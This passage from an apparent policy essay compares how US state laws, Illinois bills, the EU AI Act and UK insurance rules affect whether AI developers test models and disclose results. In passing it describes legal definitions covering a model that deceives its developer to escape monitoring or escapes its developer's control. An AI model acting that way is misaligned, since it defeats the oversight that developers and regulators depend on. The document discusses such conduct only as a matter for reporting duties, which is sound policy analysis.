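Courts have also disagreed about what the Act protects. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use it to withhold incident reports that state law required them to make. Legislators who want to protect some documents and require others therefore have to specify which documents fall into each group.

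Aviation rules protect people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and survived. They told their company, but pilots at other airlines did not hear about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such mistakes, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA can still record it but normally will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five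 years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so the arrangement clearly gets people to write them. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to establish, because flying has become safer for many reasons and voluntary reports can't show how common a mistake is.

An AI version might protect a red-teamer who reports an alarming conversation to an outside body. That would help when staff know about a danger but the company would prefer not to record it. It would help less when nobody has run the test, because a pilot notices a mistake during a normal flight, whereas someone has to pay for an evaluation.

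None of these protections deals with insurance. A developer whose audit was privileged in court would still have to tell a British insurer about the failures the audit found, and might lose the privilege by sharing the report. To remove the insurance penalty, legislators would have to change insurance law too, for example by preventing insurers from cancelling a policy over a fault that the company promptly reported and repaired.

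### Illinois SB 3444

The best-known American proposal to shield AI companies, the Illinois bill SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), goes much further than any of these. It would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published and followed a safety protocol and had published a transparency report when it released the model.

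A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm must have happened through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore not affect a lawsuit over one user's suicide.

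The trade publication PPC Land says that OpenAI supported the bill and that critics found it unusually permissive. The bill has made little progress, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

The bill would give developers a reason to publish documents but not necessarily to investigate. The protocol has to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures. The bill sets no minimum for those tests, and the developer can redact both the protocol and the report to protect trade secrets and proprietary information.

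Another exception rewards ignorance directly. The developer need not publish either document if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. Testing the new model may reveal a difference and lose the developer the exception, so a developer that skips the tests can more easily say that it foresaw none. A court could still decide that this was not reasonable.

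The condition about recklessness has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, and $10 million of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 0.3 percent. Without the shield, an uninsured developer that could pay the damages would reduce its expected liability from $50 million to $15 million, so the work would be worthwhile. With the shield, it would owe nothing either way and would gain nothing financially from spending the $10 million. If it tested, found the fault and released the model anyway, a court might call that reckless, restoring the $50 million expected liability. Not testing would therefore be the safest choice financially, provided the developer's published protocol did not promise the test.

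Two other routes to the shield are more demanding. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or sign an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models and publish information about those already released. If the bill offered only the federal route, a developer that wanted the shield would at least have to let the agency test its models.

### Narrower safe harbours

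A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025), a policy analyst at an American advocacy group, calls immunity in return for audits and disclosure a "carrot". Haykel explains that, in principle, this immunity lets companies be open about their practices, so that others can prevent harm before it happens.

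*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reported that some of the people consulted doubted whether AI companies should have a safe harbour for harm their systems cause. It reported more support for protecting independent researchers who test those systems in good faith. This protection suits the problem well because a developer cannot keep a fault unknown just by declining to look if outsiders can test its chatbot without fear of being sued by the developer. It also doesn't require hiding evidence from the people the fault hurts.

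In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already generally prevents a plaintiff from using a repair that the defendant made after an injury to prove negligence. Many courts apply the rule only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it. A legislature could extend it to evaluations that a company runs and acts on, which would reduce the risk that a good repair is used as evidence against the company.

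Any protection for testing also needs to exclude harm that the testing causes. On 15 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If the allegations are true, a broad immunity for evaluations might cover that conduct.

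### Who pays for a shield?

Keeping a test result out of court helps the company at the expense of the person suing it. An injured user's lawyers may have little other evidence. NTIA notes that people harmed by AI may be unable to prove, or even recognise, that an AI system was responsible.

Supporters of a shield can argue that the victim loses nothing, but only when it covers tests that the company would otherwise have skipped, since those records would not exist without it. Frontier developers already run hundreds of evaluations without protection, and a general privilege would hide all of those in order to encourage a few more. A privilege makes more sense for tests that hardly anyone runs, and less as those tests become common.

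A company can also meet the formal requirements for legal protection without learning much about its risks. One organisation that responded to NTIA's consultation warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly warn that insurers might respond to greater liability by demanding safeguards that look good in court but do little for safety. The many minor reporting violations in the environmental record suggest that this worry is realistic. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that ran a named test, gave the full result to a regulator and repaired the fault.

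### What American states now require

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory reporting to heavier liability because it would give insurers and regulators the incident data they lack. They note that for two decades American companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, which left cyber insurers guessing how often attacks happened and which defences worked.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies do. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they must publish summaries of their assessments and the results when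 they release a new model.

Under the law, a developer writes its own framework rather than following a list of required tests, and the state can then penalise it for not doing what the framework says. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less. But developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the exception for honest mistakes covers only statements that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that calls a model safe without having tested it would struggle to meet that standard. The UK's Insurance Act is more lenient because it requires only that a statement of belief be made in good faith.

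SB 53 also avoids penalising developers for what they find in tests. Developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceives them to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as releasing it, so it does not trigger a transparency report.

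New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It copies most of California's rules but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have regulators set minimum standards for the frameworks, so developers could not choose undemanding ones.

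In July Illinois passed SB 315, a different bill from the one OpenAI had supported. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, which is not the same as testing the model. The developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

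Levi and colleagues suggest that developers might run a trial audit before the law requires one. This is sensible, but the audit would also produce a list of the developer's failings, which the developer might then have to disclose to its insurer.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires testing more directly. A company that supplies a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red teaming). The law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

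A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other risks and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act.

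| | California | New York | Illinois (SB 315) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same | The same | Suppliers of models presumed to have systemic risk, above 10^25 operations |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly compliance audit | The developer, but it must include adversarial testing |
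| How long it must keep records | Five years for anything it redacts | The same | Audit reports for the model's life plus five years | Ten years for model documentation, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

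The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million of annual revenue earns $1 million in under 18 hours. In the earlier American example, a fully insured company whose insurer did not take repairs into account paid $1.25 million more if it tested and repaired than if it never tested. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would not have changed that company's decision.

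### Who falls outside these laws?

Most companies that use AI have no duties under any of these rules. A bank with an automated help desk has not trained a frontier model, and neither has a small software company that builds a product on one. The laws therefore leave out the small, fully insured companies that have the strongest financial reason not to test. (The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but an ordinary customer service chatbot is not one of them.)

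The American laws also cover only some dangers. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, doing something without human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The evaluation in the opening example, which measures how a chatbot treats suicidal users, would not fall under any of these laws. Even if the developer expected 60 harmful conversations a month, each would be a separate incident.

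The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes serious effects on public health that can spread at scale. A developer in the example would struggle to argue that it never needed to consider self-harm.

The duties to report incidents have a familiar weakness. They depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models will have less to report. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

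These laws could also change quickly. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Without such an override, three states may be enough to set the rules for the country. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

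### When a required record reaches the insurer

A legal duty to test changes what a developer must tell its insurer. On the narrow reading of the UK's reasonable search requirement, a developer need not create new information. But if another law has required it to run an evaluation and keep the result, that result is available, and the developer must disclose it if it is material.

Suppose an American developer buys its insurance in London. In its framework, the developer promises to test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, so California law requires it to run the test. The developer reports in its published summary that the model passed after some changes, but redacts the details. It has to keep those details for five years, and a reasonable search before renewal should find them. The insurer may be presumed to know about the published summary, but not the redacted details.

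A legal duty to run a test also affects a developer that skips it. Skipping the test becomes unusual and possibly illegal, and a prudent insurer would want to know about either. The developer could no longer argue that testing practice varies too much for the omission to matter.

California's law leaves part of the gap open because it requires developers to keep only what they redact from published documents, and those documents contain summaries. The required record may not include the transcripts behind a summary or an early test the developer left out. Requiring developers to log every evaluation they begin, including those they abandon, would help insurers more than a longer retention period.

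A testing requirement takes away the developer's choice of whether to test, but it doesn't reduce the cost of failing. If the insurer raises the premium after a failed test and ignores the fix, the developer still has a reason to pick tests it expects to pass.

### Can the insurer's defence hurt the victim?

If an insurer avoids a policy or reduces a claim for non-disclosure and the company cannot pay the difference, the victim bears the loss despite having had no part in the disclosure. Under the UK's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, someone with a claim against an insolvent company can pursue its insurer directly. But the claimant takes over the company's rights as they stand, so the insurer can still rely on the company's non-disclosure.

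Drivers in Great Britain, by contrast, must have car insurance that covers injuries to other people. The Road Traffic Act 1988 generally makes the insurer pay a victim who wins in court, even if the insurer could have avoided the policy against the driver. Since 2019, a driver's non-disclosure releases the insurer from this duty only if a court declared before the accident that the insurer could avoid the policy. Insurers rarely discover a false answer that early. After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the driver. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates the victims of drivers who have no insurance or cannot be traced.

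A rule for AI like the one for cars would prevent a dispute about disclosure from reducing the victims' compensation. In the earlier example, a developer carelessly omitted a failed evaluation, and the insurer owed only £6.25 million of a £10 million loss. Under this rule, the insurer would pay the victims £10 million and claim £3.75 million from the developer. A developer with enough money to repay the insurer would have the same reason to disclose as before. If the developer had only £1 million left, the insurer would lose the remaining £2.75 million, a loss that falls on the victims today.

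This would also give insurers a stronger reason to investigate before they sell a policy, because they could no longer count on finding a non-disclosure later to avoid paying a claim. But it works only if insurers are willing to sell, and many are now excluding AI. If the law made cover compulsory, insurers would decide which developers could operate. Insurers of frontier developers also can't spread losses across millions of customers, as motor insurers do. Compulsory cover is more realistic for common, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

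Haykel describes another way to protect victims, a "net" of no-fault compensation that pays quickly without establishing who was to blame. This could make a shield easier to justify, because victims who do not have to prove negligence need the developer's test records less. They would still need to show that the AI system injured them.

### The update that the owner ought to have installed

The UK already has a rule about software, knowledge and insurance in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the injured people and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

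Section 4 deals with owners who tamper with the software or don't update it. The policy may exclude or limit the insurer's liability for the insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from that person's failure to install an update they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe.

Suppose an owner ignores three messages about a braking update, and the car then hits a pedestrian, injuring them both. The insurer must pay the pedestrian, whatever the owner knew. It may refuse to pay for the owner's injuries, and the policy may let it recover the pedestrian's compensation from the owner. Deleting the messages unread would not help the owner, because a reasonable owner would have known what they said.

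The same rule could work for companies that deploy AI. If a developer emails a bank to say that the bank's help desk needs an urgent safety update, the bank should not be able to improve its insurance position by leaving the email unopened, and a customer who is harmed as a result should still be paid. The rule would be less useful against the developer, because a developer that never tests for a fault won't find it or send a notice about it.
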